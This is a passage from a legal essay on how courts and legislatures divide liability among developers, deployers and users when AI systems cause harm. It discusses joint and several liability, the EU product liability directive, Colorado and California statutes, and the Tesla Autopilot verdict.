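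Proportional reallocation removes this element of chance. The developer and the deployer split the loss one to three, the ratio of their fault. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* cites *Paradise Valley Hospital v. Schlossman*, in which a court divided an insolvent party's share between the two parties that could pay in proportion to their fault rather than equally. Their shares rose from 10 and 40 per cent to 20 and 80 per cent, as if the insolvent party had never taken part. The researchers chose a proportional baseline for their mock jurors partly because American courts and legislatures usually treat uncollectable shares this way.

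The threshold rule doesn't help the clinic here, because the only party above 50 per cent is the bookkeeper, who owes the clinic everything but can pay nothing. Thresholds also make small differences in fault very expensive. At 50 per cent fault the deployer would owe $450,000, and one more percentage point would make it liable for the full $900,000.

Fault percentages are too rough to determine how much a victim recovers. Barker and Steele point out that the percentages combine a party's carelessness with its contribution to the harm, and that the two have no common scale. When dividing liability among defendants, British courts have even considered whether a defendant still held profits from the wrong and how a defendant had run its defence. Errors in the percentages hurt the victim more under several liability. If the jury moves five points of fault from the deployer to the bookkeeper,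 the clinic loses another $45,000. Under joint and several liability, the same error only changes how the two companies divide the damages between them.

### Where legislatures changed the rule

Joint and several liability is the traditional rule in common law countries. By 1987, half of the US states had changed it. By about 2015, according to Barker and Steele, eight states had pure joint and several liability, eight had pure several liability, and most of the rest had a mixture. Some of these states reallocate uncollectable shares and some use a threshold. Others keep joint and several liability for economic losses, such as medical bills, and use several liability for non-economic harm, such as pain. The American Law Institute, which publishes influential summaries of US law called Restatements, set out the main variants in 2000 without choosing among them. The legal scholar Tony Weir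 called the result a "trackless morass".

Australia made nearly the opposite choice. Between 2002 and 2005, after the collapse of a large insurer, all its states and territories introduced several liability for property damage and economic loss but kept joint and several liability for personal injury. A clinic with a purely economic loss of $900,000 would usually collect $360,000 in Australia, but the full amount in a US state that limits several liability to non-economic harm. The developer did the same thing in both places, so the difference in payment could not come from a difference in its responsibility.

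The spread of several liability is weak evidence that anyone came to believe responsibility must add up to one. Barker and Steele give good reasons to doubt that legislatures adopted this fixed-sum model because they found it fairer, even though its supporters describe it as "liability according to responsibility". Legislatures made almost all of the changes, usually after lobbying by an industry or a crisis in the insurance market, and most of the law reform bodies that studied the question recommended against them. The UK, New Zealand and most of Canada kept joint and several liability as their general rule.

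### When the victim is also at fault

Suppose the jury finds the clinic 10 per cent at fault for not keeping a backup and lowers the bookkeeper's share to 50 per cent. Under the old common law rule of contributory negligence, which a few US states still apply, the clinic would get nothing. Under comparative negligence, the usual modern rule, a victim's compensation falls by the victim's own share of fault, so the clinic can claim $810,000. Some states bar the claim once the victim's share reaches 50 or 51 per cent.

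With the bookkeeper's $450,000 unpaid, the clinic still recovers only $360,000 under several liability, compared with $810,000 under joint and several liability. Some reallocation rules divide the shortfall among everyone else at fault, including the victim, in proportion to their shares. The clinic, the developer and the deployer have shares of 10, 10 and 30 per cent, so the clinic bears a fifth of the $450,000 and recovers $720,000.

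Supporters of several liability often argue that comparative negligence requires it, because a defendant's payment should match its percentage of fault just as a victim's deduction does. Courts in British Columbia and Nova Scotia accept a version of this argument and apply several liability when the victim is partly at fault. In those provinces, a faultless clinic could collect $900,000 from the two companies, but a clinic that was 10 per cent at fault for not having a backup would collect only $360,000. It would lose $540,000, six times the $90,000 that corresponds to its share of the fault.

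Barker and Steele deny that comparative negligence supports several liability. They argue that the two rules divide different things. The victim and the defendants first divide the loss according to the victim's fault, and the defendants then divide liability for the rest among themselves. The victim has no part in the second division because the victim breached no duty to the defendants. Comparing the clinic's fault with that of the people who harmed it may justify deducting 10 per cent for the missing backup, but it can't justify making a faultless clinic bear $540,000. This refutes the claim that several liability follows from comparative negligence, though there might be other reasons to adopt several liability.

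### Charging one party with another's fault

Sometimes the law adds one person's fault to another's. Under vicarious or imputed liability, for instance, an employer is usually liable for an employee's carelessness at work even if the employer did nothing wrong. If the bookkeeper had been the deployer's employee and had approved the list as part of the job, the deployer's share would rise from 30 per cent to 90 per cent. The clinic could then collect the full $900,000 from the deployer even under the 50 per cent threshold rule.

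*Spencer v. Johnson* (Panella, 2021), a decision of the Superior Court of Pennsylvania, shows how much this can matter. In 2014 Cleveland Johnson, drunk and with a suspended licence, drove his wife's work car into Keith Spencer, a pedestrian lawfully crossing the street, and left him with permanent brain injuries. Her employer, a small labour union, had given Tina Johnson the car without checking her background and did little to monitor who drove it. The jury awarded $12,983,311 and put 36 per cent of the fault on the driver, 19 per cent on his wife and 45 per cent on the union.

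Pennsylvania's Fair Share Act applies several liability to most such cases but makes a defendant jointly and severally liable if its share is at least 60 per cent. The trial court therefore held the union liable for 45 per cent of the award, about $5.8 million. The trial judge doubted that the wife's drive to a family gathering that day was part of her job. Panella disagreed. The union had supplied the car so that she could leave for a work site at any hour, so the jury could have found that she was acting within her job.

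The verdict form hadn't asked about this, and the Superior Court resolved the uncertainty in Spencer's favour. White and Williams explain in *The Pennsylvania Superior Court Suggests a New Limitation* that the court blamed the union for not requesting a more specific question. The wife's 19 per cent and the union's 45 per cent came to 64 per cent, which crossed the threshold. Adding only the wife's share would have raised the union's liability to about $8.3 million, but crossing the threshold made the union liable for all of the nearly $13 million, including the drunk driver's $4.7 million.

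The court also suggested, without needing to decide the point, that the Fair Share Act might not apply when the victim's fault is not in question. Marshall Dennehey's *Federal District Court Comments on Fair Share Act's Applicability* reports that a federal court later predicted Pennsylvania's highest court would agree. If it does, a faultless victim in Pennsylvania could rely on joint and several liability without any threshold, which would fit Barker and Steele's distinction between the two cakes.

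Imputation can also make liabilities total more than 100 per cent under several liability. Even without the threshold, Spencer could have claimed the wife's 19 per cent from either her or the union. Her liability, the union's and the driver's 36 per cent would then have totalled 119 per cent of the award. The jury's findings of fault still totalled 100 per cent, and Spencer could collect no part of the award twice.

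Imputed liability can be limited. In *Operational Agency*, a proposal for tracing harm by AI systems to people and companies, Mukherjee and Chang (2026) describe a Roman rule about slaves who managed a fund for their masters. A master was fully liable for business he had ordered the slave to conduct, but liable for other business only up to the value of the fund.

### Causes that were each enough

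All these rules apply only to people who caused the loss. In pattern (b), any one lapse was enough to erase the records, so nobody counts as a cause under the but-for test. American courts faced the same problem in fire cases. In *Anderson v. Minneapolis, St. Paul & Sault Ste. Marie Railway* (1920), a fire from a railway engine merged with another fire and burned the plaintiff's property. The railway argued that the other fire would have burned the property anyway. The Minnesota Supreme Court held that the railway could still be liable if its fire had been a material factor in the damage.

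The Wisconsin Supreme Court added a qualification in *Kingston v. Chicago & North Western Railway* (1927). Two fires had merged and destroyed the plaintiff's timber, and either alone would have destroyed it. The court held the railway liable for the whole loss, although nobody knew who had started the second fire. But it suggested that the railway might not have been liable if the second fire had been natural.

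This distinction makes the railway's liability depend on somebody else's wrongdoing. A second wrongdoer would raise that liability from nothing to the whole loss, whereas under a fixed-sum model a second wrongdoer would lower the railway's share. One reason for the distinction is that when both fires are man-made, the timber would have survived if nobody had done wrong, but a natural fire would have destroyed it anyway. Still, it is hard to see why the source of the second fire should change the railway's own connection to the burned timber. The same question arose in Kaiserman's assassin example, when a gun that fell off a shelf replaced the second assassin.

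The *Restatement (Third) of Torts* abandoned the qualification in 2010. Under section 27, if each of several acts would have caused the physical harm alone at the same time, each counts as a factual cause, even if the competing cause was innocent. Under the commentary, the rule also covers acts that are sufficient only in combination, so all three people who lean on the parked car count as causes of its destruction. The same reasoning would make the deployer and the user causes in pattern (c), where the developer's lapse caused harm only in combination with a lapse by one of them. A court would have to extend the rule from physical harm to erased data, but the causal problem is the same.

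Section 27 doesn't determine how much each party must pay. In pattern (b), a jury could find that each of the three lapses caused the whole loss and still divide the fault equally. In a state with several liability, each party would then owe $300,000, a third of the loss. The percentage assigned to a defendant therefore does not mean that the defendant caused only that share of the harm.

### When nobody knows who did it

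In the fire cases, every defendant's conduct contributed to the damage. Courts face a different problem when only one of several careless people caused the harm and nobody can tell which. In *Summers v. Tice* (1948), two hunters carelessly fired shotguns in the plaintiff's direction, and a pellet struck his eye. Each hunter was 50 per cent likely to have fired it, and the usual standard of proof requires more than that. The California Supreme Court required each hunter to prove that the pellet was not his. Neither could, so each was liable for the whole loss.

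One of the hunters almost certainly did nothing to the plaintiff's eye. He was as careless as the other, but he was not responsible for the injury in the way a fully responsible assassin is responsible for a death. The court held him liable because otherwise an innocent victim would have been left with nothing. Courts can therefore impose full liability because evidence is missing, so full liability does not prove that the law considers each defendant fully responsible for the harm.

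The California court chose proportional shares in a case where many more parties could have caused the harm. *Sindell v. Abbott Laboratories* (1980) concerned diethylstilbestrol, a drug that about 200 companies had sold for use in pregnancy. It caused cancer in some of the daughters. Judith Sindell couldn't identify which company had made the pills her mother took. The rule from *Summers* would have made a few companies liable for the entire loss, even though possibly none of them had made those pills. The court instead made each defendant liable in proportion to its share of the market, provided that the companies Sindell sued together had a substantial share.

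In 1988 the same court confirmed that each company owes only its own share. If a victim with a $900,000 loss sues makers with 40, 30 and 20 per cent of the market, she recovers $810,000 and bears the remaining $90,000.

Market shares are used here as the probabilities that each company made the pills a victim took. If one company made them all, those probabilities must add up to 100 per cent. They don't measure degrees of responsibility, since the maker alone caused the injury. The rule works because errors tend to cancel out over many claims. If all the pills were equally dangerous, a company with 30 per cent of the market would pay for about 30 per cent of the injuries, roughly what it would have paid if every victim could have identified the maker.

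That reasoning fails if some companies' products are more dangerous than others. *Beyond Market Share Liability* criticises courts for applying the rule only to perfectly interchangeable products, which has limited it to very few. AI models differ in how often they delete files by mistake, so a developer's market share would be a poor estimate of the harm it caused.

Courts that can't measure anyone's contribution sometimes divide a loss by the number of defendants. The Supreme Court of Pennsylvania (2020) reviewed an asbestos case, brought by a Mr Roverano, in which the trial judge had split liability equally after concluding that nobody could quantify the exposure from each company's products. According to Malfitano, in *Supreme Court says tort reform law doesn't apply to asbestos lawsuits*, the court ruled six to one that equal division was correct. Equal division avoids false precision,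 but it has the same weakness as the Shapley value in pattern (b), because each additional defendant reduces what the others owe.

### The British contest over asbestos

British judges and legislators have disagreed about whether careless employers should owe all of a loss or only part of it. The dispute arose over mesothelioma, a cancer that asbestos can cause decades after a worker breathes it in. A worker who had several careless employers couldn't prove which one's asbestos had caused the disease, so none of them was liable under the but-for test. In *Fairchild v Glenhaven Funeral Services* (2002), the House of Lords, then the UK's highest court, let such workers succeed by proving that an employer had materially increased the risk. Nobody in that case argued that the employers should owe only shares of the loss, so it didn't settle that question.

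In May 2006, in *Barker v Corus*, a majority of the House of Lords decided that each employer owed damages only in proportion to its contribution to the risk. Lord Hoffmann reasoned that since the employers were liable for creating a risk, the damage was the risk itself, and risks can be divided. Lady Hale agreed with the outcome but regarded the disease, not the risk, as the damage. She accepted that the disease was indivisible but thought it fair for each employer to pay only a share. Lord Rodger dissented, objecting that the majority was helping wrongdoers and their insurers at the expense of sick workers.

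Suppose three employers exposed a worker to asbestos at the same intensity, for one year, three years and six years, and the third is now insolvent and uninsured. If the loss is £900,000, the worker's family would recover £360,000 from the other two under *Barker*. Parliament reversed that result less than three months after that decision. Section 3 of the Compensation Act 2006 makes each responsible employer liable for the whole of the damage from mesothelioma, so the family could now recover £900,000. The employers can still claim contributions from one another, normally according to how long each exposed the worker.

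In May 2015, the UK Supreme Court ruled that *Barker* was still the common law, although Barker and Steele believed that British courts had since abandoned proportionate liability at common law too. The case came from Guernsey, where the Act doesn't apply, but the ruling also matters in England because the Act covers only mesothelioma. In *Heneghan v Manchester Dry Docks* (2016), a man had died of lung cancer after working with asbestos for several employers. The Court of Appeal limited his estate's damages to 35.2 per cent of its loss, the proportion of his exposure that came from the employers the estate had sued.

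An employer may therefore owe full damages for one cancer and a small share for another, although it broke the same duty in the same way. Parliament had decided who should bear the risk that former employers and their insurers had disappeared, but only for the disease that had caused the public controversy. Lady Hale's position is more instructive for questions about responsibility, because she treated the harm as indivisible but still divided the payments.

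### How much each defendant should owe

Defendants and their insurers object that joint and several liability makes them pay for more than their own responsibility. This assumes that the developer's 10 per cent measures its responsibility for the clinic's loss, but the jury reached that figure by comparing the developer with the deployer and the bookkeeper. Suppose that in pattern (a), where all three signals were needed, two harmless electrical faults had produced the other two signals instead of the deployer's and bookkeeper's lapses. The developer would have been the only wrongdoer, and under the ordinary law it would have owed all $900,000.

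Under several liability, replacing the two electrical faults with two careless people reduces the developer's bill to $90,000. If one of those people has no money, the clinic ends up worse off because three wrongdoers harmed it rather than one. In 1988, the legal scholar Richard Wright based a well-known defence of joint and several liability on this difference between comparative shares and individual responsibility.

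Kaiserman avoids the objection by reducing the developer's liability in both versions. In most cases, tort law makes a defendant either fully liable for a loss or not liable at all. Kaiserman argues that liability should instead match causal contribution. He derives this principle from corrective justice, the idea that tort law exists to make wrongdoers repair the losses they wrongfully cause. On his view, someone whose wrongdoing only contributed to a loss has a duty to repair only part of it. An electrical fault can contribute as much as a careless bookkeeper, so it can reduce the developer's liability by as much.

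That is a more radical proposal than several liability, because it leaves victims with part of their loss even when there is only one wrongdoer and that wrongdoer is rich. Kaiserman's shares also differ from the jury's because they depend only on causal contribution. If each lapse had an independent 50 per cent chance of happening, his measure gives these amounts for the $900,000 loss, using each party's largest contribution in pattern (c):

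| Pattern | Developer owes up to | Deployer owes up to | User owes up to | Clinic recovers if the user can't pay |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| (a) All three needed | $300,000 | $300,000 | $300,000 | $600,000 |
| (b) Any one enough | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 | $900,000 |
| (c) Developer plus one | $540,000 | $360,000 | $360,000 | $900,000 |

The principle therefore supports several liability in pattern (a) and joint and several liability in pattern (b). The clinic would lose $300,000 if the storage software needed three signals and nothing if it needed one. This difference would be hard to justify to the clinic, which had no more reason than the three defendants to know about the software's deletion rule.

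Corrective justice can also support the opposite conclusion about pattern (a). If repairing a wrong means putting victims where they would have been without it, the developer owes the full $900,000, because the test it skipped would have saved every file. This interpretation does not justify full liability in pattern (b), where the clinic would have lost its records whatever the developer did. Defenders of joint and several liability usually make a more general claim, that each defendant wronged the victim with respect to the whole loss. Each of the three defendants' lapses helped to erase every file. But Kaiserman can accept this and reply that a person can wrong someone with respect to a whole loss while contributing to it only to a degree.

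Someone has to bear the share that the bookkeeper can't pay. Defenders of joint and several liability argue that it should be the solvent wrongdoers who provably helped to cause the loss, not the innocent victim. They are comparing the careless developer with the clinic, which was not careless, rather than with the bookkeeper. Their argument doesn't require the developer to be fully responsible. Someone could believe that responsibility always adds up to one and that the developer has only a tenth of it, and still think the two companies should guarantee the bookkeeper's share. I find this a firmer basis for joint and several liability than any theory of full responsibility, because it holds whether or not responsibility must add up to one.

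This argument becomes less convincing as a defendant's fault gets smaller. *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* gives an example in which the victim and one defendant are each 1 per cent at fault for a $100,000 loss, and the other defendant is 98 per cent at fault. The victim can collect $99,000 from the first defendant, even though they were equally at fault. Victims also differ in how well they can protect themselves. Barker and Steele note that people rarely insure themselves against personal injury, whereas insurance for property and economic losses is more common. A clinic might have insured its records or checked that its bookkeeper had insurance, which gives some support to Australia's distinction between these kinds of loss.

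The New Zealand Law Commission proposed a narrower exception in 2014. It would keep joint and several liability but let courts reduce what a minor defendant owes if the full amount would be unduly harsh. The victim would have to receive an effective remedy and at least half of the loss. A court could therefore reduce the $630,000 that the developer would otherwise pay for a tenth of the fault, but it would have to leave the clinic with at least $450,000 in compensation.

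## How current law divides harm involving AI

Recent AI laws differ on whether one company can be liable for a victim's entire loss. The European Union lets a victim recover the full amount from any liable company, while Colorado requires courts to divide fault between developers and deployers. California has banned one defense without changing how courts determine each party's share. None of these laws assigns a share to the AI system itself.

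### The European Union's product liability directive

The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2024/2853* (2024) replaces product liability rules from 1985. It makes companies liable for damage from defective products whether or not they were at fault, and it counts software, including AI systems, as a product. A product is defective if it lacks the safety that the public is entitled to expect or that the law requires. The new rules apply to products placed on the EU market or put into service after 9 December 2026, and older products stay under the 1985 rules. A substantial change to an AI system, through an update or continued learning, makes it a new product, so a system already in use can later come under the new rules.

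Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write the directive into national law. If a state is late, victims there can't rely on the directive itself to sue a private company. They have to sue under existing national law, which courts must interpret in line with the directive as far as they can.

The dental clinic in the records case could not use these rules, because only individuals can claim, not companies. The directive also excludes data used for professional purposes, so even a dentist who ran the clinic in her own name would have to rely on contract or negligence law.

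Suppose instead that the agent erases a retired teacher's digitised family films, which cost €9,000 to restore. The developer's model was defective, the deployer had typed in the wrong retention period, and the teacher's nephew approved the deletion list without reading it. As in pattern (a), the agent needed all three signals. The deployer sells the agent under its own name, so it counts as the manufacturer of the finished product, and the developer counts as the manufacturer of a defective component. Four articles then determine who owes what:

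- Under Article 8, the manufacturer of the product and the manufacturer of the component are both liable.
- Under Article 12, they are jointly and severally liable, so the teacher can collect the €9,000 from either.
- Under Article 13, the nephew's carelessness doesn't reduce what either company owes her.
- Under Article 14, the company that pays can pursue the other for a contribution, in accordance with national law.

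The directive contains no formula for each company's contribution. If a national court split the loss equally, each company would ultimately pay €4,500, but another court could divide it differently.

If the teacher had carelessly approved the list herself, a court could have reduced her compensation or refused it. Her approval would have had the same causal role as her nephew's, but the directive allows a reduction for a victim's fault and not for a third party's, even if the third party is a criminal. Its preamble gives the example of an outsider who exploits a security weakness in a product, which does not reduce the manufacturer's liability. The same would presumably apply to an outsider who planted hidden instructions for the agent, provided that the weakness made the agent defective. Kaiserman's principle, that liability should match causal contribution, would reduce the companies'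 liability in all of these cases.

The list of companies that can be liable covers manufacturers, importers, distributors and a few others in the supply chain, but not a business that merely uses an AI system. Such a business becomes liable as a manufacturer if it substantially modifies the product and then supplies it or puts it into service. A component manufacturer can avoid liability by proving that the defect came from the design of the finished product or from the other manufacturer's instructions. If the developer's model had worked properly until the deployer told the developer to remove a safety check, only the deployer might be liable.

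The companies' liabilities to the teacher add up to €18,000 for a €9,000 loss, which is consistent with the view that each is fully responsible. But the directive's preamble justifies joint and several liability by the need to protect people, and ignoring third parties' contributions by the interests of consumers. Since liability doesn't depend on fault, a company can owe the whole loss without deserving any blame. The directive is therefore better evidence of how lawmakers chose to assign the risk that another contributor can't pay than of any theory of responsibility.

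The directive also leaves the hardest causal case open. In pattern (b), where any one signal was enough, the companies could argue that the nephew's approval would have erased the films anyway. Article 13 doesn't settle this, because it applies only when the defect and the third party's act both caused the damage, and the directive doesn't define causation. National courts will have to decide whether an act counts as a cause when it was sufficient for a loss but not necessary.

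The directive makes causation easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence, and presumes that the product was defective if the company doesn't. When technical complexity makes proof excessively difficult, the teacher only needs to show that a defect, or its link to her loss, is likely. The preamble mentions cases in which a victim would otherwise have to explain how an AI system works internally. The company can still rebut the presumption, but uncertainty about what happened inside the agent now mainly disadvantages the company.

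### Colorado's relative fault

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189*, which the governor approved on 14 May 2026, divides fault between developers and deployers in certain discrimination claims. According to *A view from DC* (Zweifel-Keegan, 2026), it replaces a 2024 AI Act that the state never implemented. It covers technology that processes personal data and materially influences important decisions about people, such as those on hiring, loans, housing, insurance and health care. It applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027.

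In lawsuits for unlawful discrimination under existing state law, section 6-1-1707 requires a court to allocate fault among the deployers and developers according to their relative fault. Suppose a rejected job applicant proves that a hiring tool discriminated against her and wins $100,000 in damages. The jury puts 40 per cent of the fault on the developer, which ignored a known bias in its training data, and 60 per cent on the employer, which ignored complaints about the tool. If several liability applies and the developer is insolvent, the applicant recovers only the employer's share, $60,000.

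The section's title includes the words "no joint and several liability", but its text only provides that nothing in the section creates such liability "except to the extent permitted under existing law". An applicant who already had a right to collect the full amount from one defendant would therefore appear to keep that right. The law also doesn't allow courts to assign the applicant a share of the fault unless existing law already does.

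Colorado's rule divides a fixed total of fault among contributors that the legislature listed in advance. The list excludes the AI system and any company whose component ended up in a hiring tool without the company's actual knowledge. A developer can also avoid liability under this section if the deployer used its product in a way the developer never intended, documented, marketed, advertised, configured or contracted for.

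This last rule can produce odd results. Suppose an employer buys a tool for ranking sales leads and uses it to rank job applicants. The developer owes nothing under section 6-1-1707, and the employer bears all of the fault. Although the misuse is a good reason to blame the employer more, it is a weaker reason to blame the developer less, especially if the developer could foresee this use and did nothing about it. A jury that could consider both companies might assign the developer 10 or 20 per cent of the fault. The rule is easier to defend as a way to make liability predictable for developers than as a measure of responsibility.

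xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, challenged the 2024 act in court. Chambers' *Artificial Intelligence 2026* (2026) reports that the Colorado Attorney General's Office agreed not to enforce that act or any replacement until the court rules on xAI's request for a preliminary injunction. The agreement may matter little for section 6-1-1707, because it doesn't appear to cover suits under existing discrimination law. The Colorado General Assembly's *Automated Decision-Making Technology* explains that the law sets out how courts allocate fault in those suits but creates no new right for individuals to sue.

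The European directive and Colorado's rule address different problems, so they don't contradict each other. Colorado's rule covers only discrimination, which the directive doesn't cover by itself. A European job applicant would therefore have to use other laws, and a Colorado resident whose films an agent erased couldn't use section 6-1-1707. The directive also imposes liability without fault, while Colorado's rule divides it by relative fault. Lawmakers might reasonably want a victim to collect everything from the maker of a dangerous product and still prefer shares when two companies have jointly produced an unfair decision.

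### California and the autonomous AI defence

California's Assembly Bill 316, which took effect on 1 January 2026, created *Civil Code section 1714.46*. Under this section, a defendant who developed, modified or used AI that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI "autonomously caused the harm".

The California Senate Rules Committee's *AB 316* (2025), an analysis for legislators, found no example of a defendant who had won by arguing that the AI itself was responsible. It cites a Canadian case in which a company tried. In 2022, Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger, Jake Moffatt, that he could apply for a bereavement discount after booking his flight. The airline refused the discount and argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A tribunal in British Columbia rejected this argument and ordered the airline to pay Moffatt $812.02 in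 damages and fees.

Under the California law, defendants can still present evidence about causation, foreseeability, and the comparative fault of "any other person or entity". Legislators clarified these exceptions after the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade group TechNet objected that courts might exclude all evidence about what an AI system had done. The law firm Baker Botts describes the resulting ban as "narrow but targeted".

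Under this law, the deployer in the records case could not blame the agent. It could still show that the developer's model had labelled the records wrongly or that the bookkeeper had approved the list. It could also argue that nobody could have foreseen what the agent would do, which is close to the argument the law forbids. If that argument succeeded and nobody had been careless, the clinic could lose a negligence claim against all three parties. The law therefore prevents a company from using the agent's autonomy as a complete defence, but it doesn't close every responsibility gap.

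The European directive goes further. According to its preamble, a manufacturer that designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour should remain liable for harm that behaviour causes. But the directive too has a gap, because a company can escape liability by proving that the most advanced scientific and technical knowledge of the time could not have revealed the defect, unless the member state has removed that defence.

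Assembly Bill 316 also doesn't change how the human parties' shares combine. Since 1986, California has limited joint and several liability in injury cases to economic losses. If a delivery robot injures a pedestrian who has $100,000 in medical bills and $50,000 in damages for pain, a deployer with 30 per cent of the fault can owe her $100,000 plus 30 per cent of $50,000, or $115,000.

Assembly Bill 316 also does not determine where the AI system's share goes if jurors are inclined to give it one. Some of the mock jurors moved that share to the victim or the user. A verdict that did the same could comply with the law, because the law restricts what defendants argue, not how jurors reason.

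### Benavides v. Tesla

On 25 April 2019, George McGee was driving a 2019 Tesla Model S in Key Largo, Florida, with its Autopilot driver assistance system engaged. He dropped his phone and bent down to look for it. According to Electrek, the car ran a stop sign and a flashing red light at about 62 miles per hour and hit a parked Chevrolet Tahoe. The crash killed Naibel Benavides Leon, 22, who was standing beside the Tahoe, and severely injured her boyfriend, Dillon Angulo.

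Benavides's estate and Angulo sued Tesla. In August 2025 a federal jury in Miami found Tesla 33 per cent responsible, leaving 67 per cent to McGee. According to AP News' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $200 million in Autopilot crash case* (2025), the jury held that Tesla's technology had failed and that a reckless driver could not take all the blame. Insurance Journal's *Judge Upholds $243M Verdict Against Tesla Over Fatal Autopilot Crash* (2026) gives the amounts Tesla has to pay, and Electrek gives the total compensation from which they were calculated using the jury's percentage.

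| Part of the verdict | Amount | Depends on Tesla's 33 per cent? |
|---|---|---|
| Compensation for the whole loss | About $129 million | No, it is the amount to divide |
| Tesla's part, to the Benavides estate | $19.5 million | Yes |
| Tesla's part, to Angulo | $23.1 million | Yes |
| The remaining compensation | About $86 million | Yes, and Tesla doesn't owe it |
| Punitive damages against Tesla | $200 million | No |

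Florida generally applies several liability, so Tesla owes only about a third of the compensation. Insurance Journal reports that McGee had already settled with the plaintiffs. Few drivers could pay the remaining $86 million, and unless his settlement came close to that, the victims bear the difference. If the same crash happened in the European Union under the new directive and a court found the car defective, McGee's carelessness would count as the act of a third party, and Tesla would owe the victims the full $129 million in compensation for the same loss.

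The $200 million in punitive damages, which the estate and Angulo are to split, follows different rules. The law firm Hanson Bridgett (2025) reports that the judge told jurors to consider how much Tesla knew about the danger, how bad its misconduct was and how much money it had, and to choose an amount large enough to punish Tesla without destroying it financially. None of these instructions concerned how Tesla's fault compared with McGee's.

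Tesla therefore owes about $243 million, nearly twice the victims' whole loss, although it had a third of the fault. The total can exceed the loss because only the compensation is a share of that loss, while the punitive damages are for Tesla's own conduct. If McGee had been more careful and had looked away only for a moment, Tesla's percentage of the fault might have been much higher, but its knowledge of Autopilot's risks would have been the same.

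In a statement reproduced in Value the Markets' *Jury orders Tesla to pay more than $240 million in Autopilot crash case*, Tesla accused the plaintiffs of blaming the car when the driver, McGee, had "admitted and accepted responsibility". His admission is good evidence that he was responsible. It counts against Tesla's responsibility only if we assume that total responsibility is fixed, and even then it would clear Tesla only if it showed that McGee's share was 100 per cent.

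### The appeal and the cap on punitive damages

In February 2026 Judge Beth Bloom upheld the verdict, finding that the trial evidence "more than supports" it and that Tesla had raised no new arguments. Tesla appealed to the federal Court of Appeals for the Eleventh Circuit, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla Inc* (2026) lists the appeal as pending. In July the Chamber and other business groups asked the court to throw out the verdict. They object to the punitive award and to what they see as a new duty to install safety features that are not industry standard.

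The Washington Legal Foundation's *WLF Asks Eleventh Circuit to Reverse Punitive Damages Award Against Tesla* (2026) makes two arguments against the punitive damages. The first is that Tesla did nothing reprehensible enough to deserve punishment, which would be decisive if it were right. The second is that the jury found the driver, McGee, "primarily responsible for the accident". This is a weak reason by itself, because a finding that McGee was twice as much at fault as Tesla doesn't establish whether Tesla's conduct was mildly careless or outrageous. A court could fully punish the lesser of two serious wrongdoers, as with Nozick's two murderers.

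Fault shares may still affect the punitive damages indirectly. The attorneys general of Florida, Alabama and Georgia have asked the court to cancel the judgment or at least reduce the punitive damages to three times the compensatory damages, according to the Chinese news site 凤凰网科技 (2026). They argue that the trial court failed to apply a cap in Florida law. The result depends on which compensation the court multiplies:

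| Amount that the court multiplies by three | Highest punitive award | Effect on the $200 million |
|---|---|---|
| Tesla's own part, $42.6 million | $127.8 million | A reduction of $72.2 million |
| The whole compensation, about $129 million | About $387 million | None |

The cap on punitive damages helps Tesla only if the court calculates it from Tesla's share of the compensation. Then each percentage point of fault adds about $1.3 million to the compensation Tesla owes and about $3.9 million to the highest possible punitive award. The cap would allow the full $200 million if the jury had assigned Tesla about 52 per cent of the fault, but not at 33 per cent. So even if a jury judged Tesla's conduct the same way, Tesla's punishment could be much smaller because the driver behaved worse. This may be an acceptable side effect of a simple limit on jury awards, but as a principle of punishment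 it has the same flaw as reducing an assassin's sentence because the police found a second assassin.

### Contracts that move the cost

A company other than the one the law holds liable often ends up paying, because companies can agree in advance on an indemnity, a promise by one to cover another's liability. Suppose the employer in the Colorado hiring example had promised, when it licensed the tool, to cover any claim against the developer. The table is based on the assumptions that liability is several and that Colorado's restrictions on such promises don't apply.

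| Situation | Developer finally pays | Employer finally pays | Applicant recovers |
|---|---|---|---|
| No indemnity | $40,000 | $60,000 | $100,000 |
| The employer covers the developer | $0 | $100,000 | $100,000 |
| The employer promised to, but is insolvent | $40,000 | $0 | $40,000 |

The jury's percentages are the same in every row. An indemnity moves money between the companies without reducing the applicant's claim against either, and it is only as reliable as the company that gave it. The final payments can total exactly $100,000 without matching anyone's share of the fault. This is a good reason not to infer responsibility from who pays, since a developer that ignored a bias in its data would otherwise become less responsible for the discrimination by negotiating a better contract.

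Colorado bans this kind of indemnity in the discrimination cases that section 6-1-1707 covers. A contract between a developer and a deployer is void to the extent that it protects either from liability for its own acts or omissions, so the outcome in the second row of the table could not happen. The ban exempts developers whose customers misuse a product, if the developer supplied the documentation that the law requires. The companies may also buy insurance, which likewise moves the cost away from the wrongdoer. But an insurer can charge a careless developer more, while an employer that signs a standard contract may not know what risk it has accepted.

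Article 15 of the European directive bars contracts from limiting what a company owes an injured person. To help small software firms, the directive specifically allows a manufacturer that builds such a firm's software into its product to agree not to recover compensation from the firm if the software is defective. These are broadly firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in turnover or assets.

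In the example of the erased films, suppose the developer is a small firm with such an agreement, and a national court would otherwise split the loss equally. If the teacher collects the €9,000 from the deployer, the deployer bears all of it. If she collects from the developer, the agreement doesn't obviously help, because it only stops claims by the deployer. The developer could recover €4,500 from the deployer and would bear the rest. A cautious small developer would therefore also ask for an indemnity, so that its final cost didn't depend on whom the teacher sued.

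### Bills in the US Congress

Congress could add a federal rule to these state laws or replace some of them. Two bills from 2025 take opposite approaches to who can be sued. The AI LEAD Act, which Senators Dick Durbin and Josh Hawley introduced in September, would treat AI systems as products and let people sue developers under federal law for harm from defective ones. A deployer that substantially modified or intentionally misused a system could be liable as if it were the developer.

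Senator Cynthia Lummis's RISE Act, from June 2025, would instead protect developers from some lawsuits when a professional, such as a doctor or lawyer, used their system to serve a client. To qualify, a developer would have to publish information about how the system works and where it fails. If a doctor relied on a diagnostic tool that contributed to a patient's injury, the patient might be able to sue only the doctor. Under several liability, a court would have to decide whether to assign the protected developer a share of the fault. The patient couldn't recover that share of the damages if the court assigned it to the developer, and the doctor would have to pay it otherwise. The bill will lapse if Congress doesn't pass it before the current term ends in early January 2027.

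## Designing remedies for compensation, deterrence and accountability

The laws described so far mostly determine who pays a victim and how much. A remedy can also give companies a reason to take more care or make them account for what they did. A fixed total fits compensation much better than it fits deterrence or accountability.

### Remedies that several parties can owe in full

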